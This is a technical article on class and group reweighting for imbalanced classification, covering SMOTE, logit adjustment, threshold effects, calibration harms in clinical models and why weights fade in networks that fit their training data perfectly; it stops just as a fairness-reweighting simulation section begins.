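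### The common schemes

If a training set has 900 majority examples and 100 minority ones, inverse-frequency weighting gives them weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, so a minority example counts nine times as much. With severe imbalance the ratio can reach hundreds, and *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reports that such weights usually do poorly on real data. Some developers use the square root of the ratio instead, which is 3 in the example above.

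Cui and colleagues argue that each new example of a class adds less than the one before, because it may nearly duplicate an example already in the data. Suppose a class consists of N distinct prototypes and the first n − 1 examples cover E_(n−1) of them on average. The next example is a repeat with probability E_(n−1)/N, so E_n = 1 + (1 − 1/N)E_(n−1). This adds up to

E_n = (1 − β^n)/(1 − β), with β = 1 − 1/N

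The scheme weights each example by one over E_n, the effective number of examples in its class. Nobody knows N, so in practice the developer picks one β for all classes. At β = 0 every example has the same weight, and as β approaches 1 the scheme approaches inverse-frequency weighting.

| Scheme | Weight of a minority example (majority example = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| No weighting | 1 |
| Effective number, β = 0.99 | 1.6 |
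| Inverse square root of frequency | 3 |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 6.2 |
| Inverse frequency | 9 |

Other schemes change the data. Random oversampling draws minority examples repeatedly until the classes are the same size, and including each one nine times has the same effect on the training loss as a weight of 9. Random undersampling discards majority examples until only 100 remain. SMOTE, a 2002 method that more than 34,000 works have cited, creates new minority examples. It takes a minority example, chooses one of its five nearest minority neighbours, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*).

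Logit adjustment corrects the model's scores without changing the data. A neural network gives each class a score, or logit, which is the logarithm of its probability up to a constant. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) subtracts from each logit τ times the logarithm of the class's share of the data, where τ is usually close to 1. Suppose three classes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the data, and the model gives an image probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With τ = 1, the adjustment divides each probability by the class's share, giving 0.8, 2.2 and 10. The prediction switches from the first class to the third, whose probability is ten times its share of the data.

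The same correction can go into the loss during training. Menon and colleagues prove that minimising any loss in a certain family targets the lowest balanced error, the mean of the per-class error rates. The family includes inverse-frequency weighting and the logit-adjusted loss. With unlimited data and a flexible model they lead to the same predictions, though with a real network their results may differ. Several popular losses that demand a larger margin for rare classes are outside the family and can miss the lowest balanced error even with unlimited data.

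Some fairness methods, including one by Kamiran and Calders that the simulations below use, set a weight for each combination of group and label.

### How the weights move the threshold

Give each positive example weight w1 and each negative one weight w0, so that a missed positive costs w1 and a false alarm costs w0. As with any unequal costs, this moves the Bayes-optimal threshold on η(x), the probability P(y = 1 | x), away from 1/2. The best classifier now predicts "positive" when

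η(x) > w0/(w0 + w1)

Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020) state this as a lemma in *Class-Weighted Classification*. If the share of positives is p, the inverse-frequency weights are w1 = 1/p and w0 = 1/(1 − p), and the threshold becomes p. With 5% positives, the classifier predicts "positive" for anyone whose risk is above 5%, which is the average risk.

Sampling moves the threshold in the same way. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that multiplying the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t) makes a learner with a threshold of 1/2 behave as if its threshold were t. For t = 0.05 the factor is 1/19, which cuts 950 negatives to 50.

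A threshold of 5% amounts to treating one missed positive as equal to 19 false alarms. Inverse-frequency weighting sets this ratio from the class counts, which have no particular connection to how harmful the errors are. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that a clinical threshold should come from the consequences of treatment. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, whatever the share of ill patients in the training data. Elkan advised training on the data as they are and accounting for the consequences of errors afterwards.

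### A case with two bell curves

Suppose 5% of cases are positive and there is one input, x. Within each class, x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The log-odds of a positive label are then 2x − ln 19, or about 2x − 2.94.

The ordinary Bayes-optimal classifier predicts "positive" when these log-odds are above zero, which means x > 1.47. Most positives lie below that point. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, give the share of missed positives for such cases as

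Φ(−d/2 + ln(π_0/π_1)/d)

where d is the distance between the means, Φ is the normal distribution function, and π_0 and π_1 are the class shares. Here this is Φ(0.47), or 68%. Inverse-frequency weights remove the logarithm from the formula and move the cut-off to x = 0, where the classifier errs on 15.9% of each class.

| Rule | Cut-off on x | Positives missed | Errors on negatives | Average error |
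| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "negative" | none | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |
| ERM | 1.47 | 68.2% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Inverse square root weights | 0.74 | 39.6% | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

These figures assume unlimited data, so ERM's misses do not come from too few examples or a poor algorithm. Among 1,000 people, 50 of them positive, ERM finds 16 positives and raises 6 false alarms. Inverse-frequency weighting finds 42 positives and raises 151 false alarms, so about a fifth of its positive predictions are correct, compared with about seven in ten for ERM.

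In this case inverse-frequency weighting also solves the min-max problem over the two classes. Replacing x with −x swaps the two distributions, so the classes are equally hard to classify. When the classes have equal total weight, the best cut-off is the midpoint, where their risks are equal. Moving the cut-off in either direction raises one of the risks.

The symmetry disappears if the positives are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Inverse-frequency weights now predict "positive" above 0.24, and also below −3.57, because very low values are rare among the tightly clustered negatives. The classifier misses 34.0% of positives and misclassifies 11.3% of negatives. The min-max classifier has a risk of 24.5% on both classes. To reach it, the positives need about 65% of the total weight, so each positive has to count about 35 times as much as a negative instead of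 19 times. The right weights depend on how hard each class is to predict, so they can't be worked out from the class counts alone.

Choosing the wrong weights causes an error that more data cannot remove. In their class-weighting paper, Xu and colleagues bound this error by the distance between the two thresholds multiplied by the share of cases whose η(x) lies between them, up to a factor for the size of the weights. In the example with equal spreads, 17% of people have a risk between 5% and 50%. If the goal is to minimise ordinary error, treating them all as positive raises it by 11.8 percentage points, and the bound is 15.3 points.

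When the right class weights are unknown, Xu and colleagues suggest minimising the largest weighted risk over all weightings in which no class gets more than 1/α times its share of the data. With α = 1 this is ERM, and with α at or below the rarest class's share it is the min-max problem over classes. For 5% positives and α = 0.1, the positives can receive at most half of the total weight. That is enough to reach the min-max classifier in the case with equal spreads, but not in the case with unequal spreads.

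Exact balance is often unnecessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a similar model with a real signal, a misleading one and four groups. They calculate the mean accuracy over the four groups for nearly 118,000 mixes of training data. Perfect balance gives 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes, some of them far from balanced, give at least 91.8%. When groups are expensive to sample, getting from near balance to exact balance may not be worth the cost.

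### Probabilities that are too high

Many users want a probability as well as a label. A doctor may tell a patient the risk, or compare it with the risk of an operation. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk turn out positive.

Weighted training breaks this, because the model learns the probabilities of a population in which positives are more common. It multiplies the odds of a positive label by w1/w0:

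q/(1 − q) = (w1/w0) × η/(1 − η)

Here q is the probability the model reports. In the example, someone with x = 0.37 has a true risk of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies the odds by 19, giving 19 to 9, and the model reports 68%. (The match with the 68% of positives that ERM misses is a coincidence.)

If the developer knows the weights, the distortion is easy to undo:

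η = w0 q/(w0 q + w1(1 − q))

Correcting for the weights turns a reported 68% back into 10%. Elkan proved the general formula for converting probabilities that are right for one base rate into probabilities that are right for another, provided that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. With a threshold of 1/2, the corrected model behaves like ERM again, so the developer also has to lower the threshold to keep the extra positives. The result has calibrated probabilities and makes the same decisions as the weighted model, but ordinary training with a lower threshold would have given both without weights.

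SMOTE does not meet the condition for Elkan's formula because its synthetic examples follow a different distribution from the real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) finds that the formula corrects tree-based models trained on undersampled data but not those trained on SMOTE data.

### Fewer effective examples

Weights also add noise. If an average gives some examples more weight than others, chance differences in the heavy ones have more influence on it. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size

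(Σ_i w_i)²/Σ_i w_i²

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, if all examples are equally noisy. For 900 examples of weight 1 and 100 of weight 9, the total weight is 1,800 and the sum of squares is 900 + 8,100 = 9,000. The effective sample size is 1,800²/9,000 = 360, so the 1,000 examples are worth about as much as 360 equal ones. This is a different quantity from Cui and colleagues' effective number, which concerns near-duplicates.

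The minority examples determine most of the result.

| Data, with equal total weight on each group | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- |
| 900 majority, 100 minority | 360 |
| 100 more majority examples | 364 |
| 100 more minority examples | 655 |
| Unlimited majority examples | 400 |
| Undersampled to 100 and 100 | 200 |

Undersampling discards 80% of the data but only 44% of the effective sample. Copying minority examples does not increase the effective sample, because the copies have the same random variation as the originals. These figures are only a guide for a fitted classifier, because its errors depend on more than one average.

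### When the weights change nothing in the limit

Reweighting groups that share the same P(y | x) does not change the best prediction. With unlimited data, a correctly specified model, meaning one whose family contains the true P(y | x), therefore gives the same answer for any positive group weights. With limited data, the weights only add noise to such a model's estimates. In the 900 and 100 example, a developer who reweighted would lose most of the precision while estimating the same P(y | x) as ordinary training.

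The weights do matter if the model cannot represent the true relationship. Suppose y = x² exactly and the model is a straight line. Group A has 90% of the data, split evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, and group B has the other 10%, all at x = 2. Unweighted least squares predicts 3.05 for B, where the true value is 4, and its errors in A are 0.21 at x = 0 and 0.42 at x = 1. If each group has half the total weight, B's error falls from 0.95 to 0.18, while A's errors rise to 0.36 and 0.73. The line cannot fit all three points, so the weights determine where its error is largest. A curve with an x² term would fit both groups exactly, whatever the weights.

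Class weights work differently, because classes do not share P(y | x). They move the threshold even when the model is perfect, but may change little else. In the two-bell-curve case, the log-odds go from 2x − 2.94 without weights to 2x with inverse-frequency weights. With unlimited data, the weights therefore change only the constant term of a correctly specified logistic regression. The model still ranks people in the same order, so it is no better at telling positives from negatives.

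Weights can also have little effect when a model fits its training data perfectly. The next section covers this case.

### The size of the minority sample sets the limit

If minority examples are the bottleneck, a cleverer algorithm may not help much. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a version of this. They consider one input between 0 and 1 and two classes whose densities cannot change faster than a fixed rate. The training data contain n_min examples of the rare class and many more of the common one, and the test data contain both classes equally. For every algorithm there is some problem of this kind on which its expected excess risk, the error above that of the best classifier, is at least

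1/(600 n_min^(1/3))

The number of majority examples does not appear because, even with unlimited majority data, the learner has to judge at each x whether the minority class is more or less dense than the majority class, and only minority examples provide information about the minority class's density.

A simple undersampling method reaches this rate. It discards majority examples until the classes are equal in size, divides the interval into K bins, and predicts the more common class in each bin. Wide bins hide differences within each bin, which adds an error of about 1/K. Narrow bins contain few examples, which adds an error of about √(K/n_min). The two errors are equal when K is about n_min^(1/3), and the excess risk is then proportional to 1/n_min^(1/3). With 1,000 rare examples, K is about ten. Halving the excess risk takes eight times as many rare examples.

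The result concerns rates on the hardest problems and does not settle the constants. An algorithm that uses all the data could still do noticeably better than undersampling, as 360 effective examples are better than 200. For example, in Chatterji and colleagues' own comparison on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, undersampling gave 53.1% accuracy and the best method gave 59.5%.

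There is also an exception to the theorem. If the groups share the same P(y | x) and their inputs overlap, majority examples help to predict for the minority. Let τ be the overlap, which is 0 when the groups have no inputs in common and 1 when their inputs have the same distribution. The lower bound becomes

1/(200 (n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ)^(1/3))

With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, an overlap of one half cuts this bound to about a third of its value with no overlap, so undersampling would discard useful data. The majority examples matter much only when the overlap is large compared with n_min/n_maj, here 1%, and Chatterji and colleagues consider that much overlap unlikely in real datasets. Their view may be too pessimistic for groups such as men and women in income data, whose recorded features often overlap heavily, although such groups may not share P(y | x).

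They also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding only dogs raised a neural network's accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio gave less than 2 points more than adding dogs alone. The networks already used weighted losses, but these had not made up for the shortage of dog photographs.

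Later bounds for less general families of classifiers depend on the minority sample in the same way. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, study training on the class-balanced risk with n examples and a positive share of p. They reduce the error bound from order 1/(p√n) to order 1/√(np), up to logarithmic factors, where np is the expected number of positives. For 10,000 examples and 1% positives, the earlier rate is 1, which guarantees nothing, and theirs is 0.1. Under a further condition on the noise, the error shrinks as fast as 1/(np), which is 0.01 in this example.

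Xia and Klusowski compare ways of adding minority examples. Their bound on the excess risk has one part for the excess risk with balanced data and another for the difference between the added examples and real ones. With SMOTE, the second part includes a term of order n_min^(−1/d), where d here is the number of inputs. For 1,000 minority examples, this is 0.03 with two inputs and 0.5 with ten. Random oversampling has no such term, so they expect it to generally do better than SMOTE unless there are few inputs. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that SMOTE is worse on any particular dataset.

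Undersampling can stop before the classes are balanced. *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models* (2024) covers models such as logistic regression when positives become ever rarer. If the developer keeps a fraction of negatives well above the positive share, the estimates are asymptotically as precise as with all the data. If the fraction is about equal to the positive share, their error shrinks at the same rate but is larger by a constant factor. For a million examples with 10,000 positives, the formula for the effective sample size gives about 39,600 if all the negatives are kept, 36,300 if a tenth are kept, and 19,900 if 1% are kept. Discarding 90% of the negatives saves most of the computing time and loses little precision.

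### Whether resampling helps in practice

Intharah and colleagues examined 69 studies that propose a resampling method, and 68 of them reported that their own method was the best overall. Only one of the 71 empirical studies in the collection compared its method with plain class weights, and only three with a moved threshold. About half of the 71 chose settings using results on the evaluation data.

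In independent comparisons, the effect of resampling varies with the model and the measure. In the largest comparison that Intharah and colleagues review, Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four fairly simple types of model. SMOTE raised the mean ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. Changing the threshold alone does not affect ROC-AUC, so resampling can improve what a weak model learns. Kovács did not test strong ensembles of trees or tuned thresholds.

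Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark to fill this gap. SMOTE beat training without resampling in 83.5% of cases by G-mean, the geometric mean of the accuracies on positives and negatives, but in only 49.7% by ROC-AUC. For random forests and gradient boosting, which are both strong methods for tabular data, training without resampling and then tuning the threshold gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did. Class weights did no better than SMOTE on any of four measures.

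The harm to calibration is clearest in medical prediction. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues trained logistic regressions to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data on 3,369 women, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. The ROC-AUC was about 0.80 with or without rebalancing. At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected model found 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. Either rebalancing the data or lowering the threshold to 0.19 brought both figures to roughly 70–75%.

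The rebalanced models overestimated the log-odds of malignancy by 1.3 to 1.5 on average. The training set had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign cases, so the formula above predicts an error of ln(2,177/518) = 1.44. At treatment thresholds of 0.3 or more, using these models was worse than treating nobody.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several types of model. Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE each lowered the median ROC-AUC by 0.002 to 0.01. They worsened the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.03 to 0.08. In a task to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, undersampling left a gradient boosting model's ROC-AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would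 have scored 0.038.

Undersampling improved the ranking in one of Andersen and colleagues' tasks, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care. The ROC-AUC of a random forest rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. They tested only full 1:1 balance and did not test recalibration, so milder resampling or a later correction might have done less damage.

Liu tested recalibration on five public datasets with tree-based models. At an imbalance of 70 to 1, undersampling raised the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, from 0.008 to 0.395. SMOTE raised it by 0.009 on average. Recalibration, which fits a simple correction to the finished model's outputs, cut the error by up to 66% and reduced the ROC-AUC by 0.002. Liu attributes most of the damage from undersampling to training sets that were too small. The changed base rate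 must also matter, since a model that learned nothing from balanced data would predict 50% for everyone, giving a calibration error of about 0.49 at this imbalance. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, which Andersen and colleagues review, standard recalibration could not fully correct the models trained on rebalanced data.

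## Why reweighting can fail in models that fit their training data perfectly

In the last section, group weights mattered when a model could not fit every case and had to get some wrong, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Large neural networks usually have enough parameters to fit every training example, even when some of the labels have been flipped. Weights then have much less effect, and with long enough training they may have none.

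### When every training loss can reach zero

The weighted training loss is Σ_i q_i ℓ_i, where q_i is the positive weight on training example i and ℓ_i is its loss, which cannot be negative. If some parameter setting makes every ℓ_i zero, the weighted loss is also zero, its lowest possible value. Any setting that leaves an example with a positive loss has a positive weighted loss, so the same settings are optimal for every choice of positive weights.

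When a model fits its training data perfectly, its worst-group training loss is zero, so an ERM solution already solves the min-max problem on the training data. The smallest weighted risk is zero for all group weights, so any choice of weights solves the dual problem. Group DRO, which multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its loss, stops changing the weights once all the losses are close to zero.

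A network that has memorised all 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land can still misclassify new ones.

### Which perfect fit gradient descent finds

Many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly but make different predictions on new cases. Reweighting the examples could still matter if it led training to a different setting. For a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, it doesn't change the classifier that training eventually approaches.

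Suppose a linear classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is trained on nine negative examples at (0, −4), (0, −3) and so on up to (0, 4), and one positive example at (4, 0). By symmetry, the coefficient on x₂ stays at zero, so the score is ax₁ + b. The classifier predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = −b/a, and any vertical line between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 4 separates the classes.

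An example's margin is its score if it is positive and minus its score if it is negative. When a margin m is large, the cross-entropy is close to e^(−m). If the positive example has weight ω and the others have weight 1, the total loss is about

9e^b + ωe^(−(4a + b))

For a given slope a, the best b makes the two terms equal, which puts the boundary at

x₁ = 2 − ln(ω/9)/(2a)

The weight moves the boundary less as a grows. Once the classes are separated, a larger a always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing a. The table gives the boundary's exact position for three weights.

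| Slope a | ω = 1 (ERM) | ω = 9 (inverse frequency) | ω = 81 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.28 | 2.00 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The limit is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weights cannot change this classifier. Giving an example a weight of 9 is equivalent to including it nine times, and repeating examples does not change the gap between the classes.

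Training approaches this limit slowly, however. The gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−2a), so the slope grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each increase of 1 in the slope multiplies the total number of steps required by about seven.

### From an experiment to a proof

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the predictions were not clearly related to the weights. The result was the same when they flipped 5% of the training labels, which made the true classes overlap but still let the network fit every example.

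They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the training data, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Weights can therefore have a large effect in ordinary fine-tuning even if they would have none with unlimited training.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a formal account of the fading effect. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, including those in group DRO. Its main condition is that each example's weight settles at a positive value.

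When a linear model is trained with squared loss on n linearly independent inputs, every weighting of the examples that reaches zero loss from the same starting point ends at the same parameters. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. The total change therefore has n adjustable coefficients, and fitting the n examples gives n equations, which have exactly one solution. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a 784-parameter linear model. ERM, inverse-frequency weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

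A similar result holds for very wide neural networks trained with squared loss. As the width grows, the difference between the reweighted and the ERM predictions shrinks to zero. With cross-entropy, the result without a penalty covers only linear models, because the parameters grow without limit and the approximation used for wide networks breaks down. Practical networks have finite width and finite training time, so the theorems describe a tendency and do not prove that reweighting fails in any particular case.

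*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that reweighting brings the training objective closer to the population error. In line with earlier work, it also finds that long training on the ordinary loss can sometimes make up for the lack of weights by making that loss very small.

### Why the limit is bad for small classes

The common limit is a problem because the maximum-margin classifier can serve a small class poorly. Suppose the classifier has one input, which is normally distributed in each class with standard deviation 1 and has mean −3 in the majority and 3 in the minority. Among 10,000 majority examples, the one nearest the minority is typically 3.85 above its class mean, at 0.85. Among ten minority examples, the one nearest the majority is typically only 1.54 below its mean, at 1.46. The boundary halfway between them,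 at about 1.16, misses 3.3% of new minority cases, whereas a boundary at 0 would miss 0.13%. The boundary is closer to the small class because the large class has more outlying examples in the training set.

Overfitting makes this worse when there are many inputs. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, simulated 10,000 examples, 15% of them from the minority class, with 4,000 inputs each. The maximum-margin classifier fitted every example, but more than half of the minority ones lay exactly at the minimum margin. Training has not pushed the scores of new minority cases outwards, so many of them fall on the wrong side. In the paper's theory, the classifier moves a larger share of minority than majority examples out to the margin because both classes share a limited capacity for overfitting, and moving the few minority examples uses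 little of it.

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, derive an approximate error rate for a similar model with a very large number of inputs. For two classes with equally strong signals and no constant term, the minority's error is

Φ(−s√n_min / √(1 + n_maj/n_min))

where s is the signal strength. With s = 1 and ten examples of each class, this is 1.3%. With 1,000 majority examples and the same ten minority ones, it is 38%. The classifier is built from sums of training examples, and random variation in the much larger majority sum drowns out the minority's signal.

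### Strong penalties and early stopping

If reweighting fails because the model fits its training data perfectly, one remedy is to prevent that fit. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where the smallest group is blond men. They fine-tuned an image network with ERM and with group DRO under three settings. The standard setting used an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, with the usual multiple of 0.0001. The strong setting raised the multiple to 0.1. In the third setting, they stopped training early.

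| Setting | Worst-group training accuracy: ERM | Worst-group training accuracy: group DRO | Worst-group test accuracy: ERM | Worst-group test accuracy: group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under the standard setting, ERM and group DRO both fit almost every training example and have the same test accuracy on the worst group. Adding a strong penalty does not help ERM, whose worst-group accuracy falls slightly. But when the network can't fit every training example, ERM fits the small group poorly and group DRO does not. Group DRO's average test accuracy is only slightly lower, at 93.5% against 95.8% for ERM with the strong penalty.

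This works in the two-dimensional example because a penalty on the slope keeps it finite. At a slope of 1, raising the weight from 1 to 81 moves the boundary from 3.28 to 0.72. But the penalty has to be strong. Zhai and colleagues prove for wide networks with squared loss that if the penalised model still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Dropout does not stop the parameters from growing. Byrd and Lipton object that with a penalty, the effect of the weights depends on the penalty's strength, and nobody has a principled way to choose one to match the other.

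The results vary between datasets. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group test accuracy against ERM's 60.0% even with standard settings, although both fitted the training set perfectly. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a stronger L2 penalty did not help but early stopping did, and group DRO then reached 77.7% against ERM's 66.0%.

Early stopping works because weights change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ERM, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it learned these distinctions at a more even pace and had learned all of them by about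 step 70.

Their theory describes a simplified network with squared loss, which learns each distinction between classes in a time inversely proportional to how strongly that distinction appears in the labels. If common classes are R times the size of rare ones, ERM takes √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones, or ten times as long for R = 100. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size reduce the ratio between the slowest and fastest distinctions to about 1.3, and it never exceeds √2 for any R. Both methods still end at the same fit. The analysis covers learning on the training set, so it doesn't show when to stop training for the best accuracy on new cases.

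### Shifts and margins that depend on group size

A different remedy lets the model fit everything but changes which perfect fit it approaches. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues, in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, propose the vector-scaling loss. For two classes and an example with label y and margin m, it is

ω_y ln(1 + e^(ι_y − Δ_y m))

Here ω_y is an ordinary class weight, ι_y is an additive shift and Δ_y is a multiplicative factor. When m is large, the loss is close to

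e^(−(Δ_y m − ι_y − ln ω_y))

The weight and the shift are fixed amounts subtracted from a margin that keeps growing, so their influence fades, while the factor Δ_y multiplies the margin and keeps its influence. Kini and colleagues prove that, for linear models on separable data, the limit depends only on the ratio of the two factors. In the two-dimensional example, a factor of 1/3 for the positive example and 1 for the negatives puts the boundary at x₁ = 1, three times as far from the positive example as from the negatives.

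A small factor Δ_y hurts the minority at the start of training because, when all the scores are zero, it affects the gradient exactly as a weight would. A factor of 1/3 then makes the minority count a third as much. The additive shift can offset this, so the vector-scaling loss combines the two, with the shift speeding up the early steps and the factor determining the solution reached at the end. The group version sets the weight, factor and shift separately for each combination of label and group.

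With two classes, Lyu and colleagues prove that changing the margin ratio changes only the constant b of the maximum-margin classifier, not the slopes, so it amounts to moving the threshold. In the example, moving the boundary from 2 to 1 after ordinary training would have given the same classifier. But groups within a class share one constant, so shifting it cannot give one group a larger margin than another.

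The effect of a shift in the loss fades with long training, but logit adjustment of the finished model still works. Mor and Carmon find that this correction does at least as well as tuned margins when all classes have equally strong signals, but that tuned margins can do better when the rare classes have stronger signals. They also find that, with three or more classes, a loss that multiplies each class's score by its own factor has a worst-class error close to one half on some very imbalanced problems, whatever the factors, while a loss that scales the differences between scores has an error near zero. When they fine-tuned a large image model, the two losses did about equally well, but the one that multiplies each score was more sensitive to tuning.

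Sagawa and colleagues found that, with a strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. They therefore add C/√n_g to each group's training loss before finding the worst group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. The addition is about eight times as large for the smallest group (56 examples) as for the largest (3,498), so training continues to reduce the smallest group's loss after it has fallen below the others'.

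Wang, Chatterji and colleagues also attribute the fading effect of weights to the exponential decay of cross-entropy, and propose a loss that falls like a power of 1/m for large margins m. If the loss is 1/m in the two-dimensional example, the best boundary for weights of 1, 9 and 81 is at 3, 2 and 1 respectively, however large the slope. Wang and colleagues found that their proposed loss, with weights, could reach a test accuracy up to 9 points higher than weighted cross-entropy. In their theory, the best weights are about the cube of the ratio between class sizes, which is much larger than inverse-frequency weights.

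### Discarding majority examples

Undersampling changes the maximum-margin classifier because it removes data points rather than reweighting them. In the one-input example, keeping ten random majority examples moves the typical boundary from 1.16 back to 0. Byrd and Lipton saw the same contrast in their networks. Removing images of cats or dogs from the training set clearly changed the share of test images the network assigned to each class, and weighting the loss to counteract the imbalance did not undo this.

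Undersampling loses information. In Mor and Carmon's formula with 1,000 majority and ten minority examples, undersampling to ten of each cuts the minority's error from 38% to 1.3%. Well-tuned margins that use all 1,010 examples reduce it to 0.08%. Mor and Carmon's approximation implies that discarding data never helps if the margins are well tuned.

Weights are also a better choice than undersampling when the model cannot quite fit the data. This often happens when a developer keeps a trained network fixed and retrains only its last layer, a linear classifier, on held-out examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analyses this case for two normally distributed classes and squared loss. If π is the minority's share and r is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples, the minority weight that gives both classes the same error is

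(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × r/(2π − r)

With 900 majority examples, 100 minority examples and 100 inputs, the formula gives minority examples a weight of 17, while inverse-frequency weighting gives them 9. If the class means are four standard deviations apart, the weight of 17 produces an error of 5.0% in both classes, compared with 9.1% after undersampling to 100 examples of each. The best possible error is 2.3%. The weight needed to equalise the two errors rises as the model comes closer to fitting all its training data, and with 200 or more inputs no finite weight is enough.

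## Simulations: who pays when minority groups are reweighted

The min-max problem uses one weight per group, and class weighting uses one per label. A popular fairness method sets a weight for each combination of group and label. If positive cases are more common in some groups than in others, this method can make a classifier miss more positive cases in a minority group. Simulations are a good way to trace this effect because the researcher sets the true probabilities and knows the correct labels.

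### Weights that make group and label independent

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to train classifiers on records of past discrimination, such as hiring decisions that favoured men, without reproducing it. They give each training example the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Each combination of group and label gets a weight equal to the share of the data it would have if group and label were independent, divided by its actual share. In an example with ten job applicants, the employer hired four of the five men and two of the five women. Hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data under independence but make up only 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, hired men 0.75 and rejected men 2. The weighted data then contain the equivalent of three hired and two rejected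 applicants of each sex.

The five women still have a total weight of five, and so do the five men, so each group has the same influence on the average as under ERM. The method changes only the balance of labels within each group. Positive cases get less weight in a group where they are more common than average, and more weight where they are less common. The fairness toolkit AIF360 includes the method.

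### A minority with more positive cases

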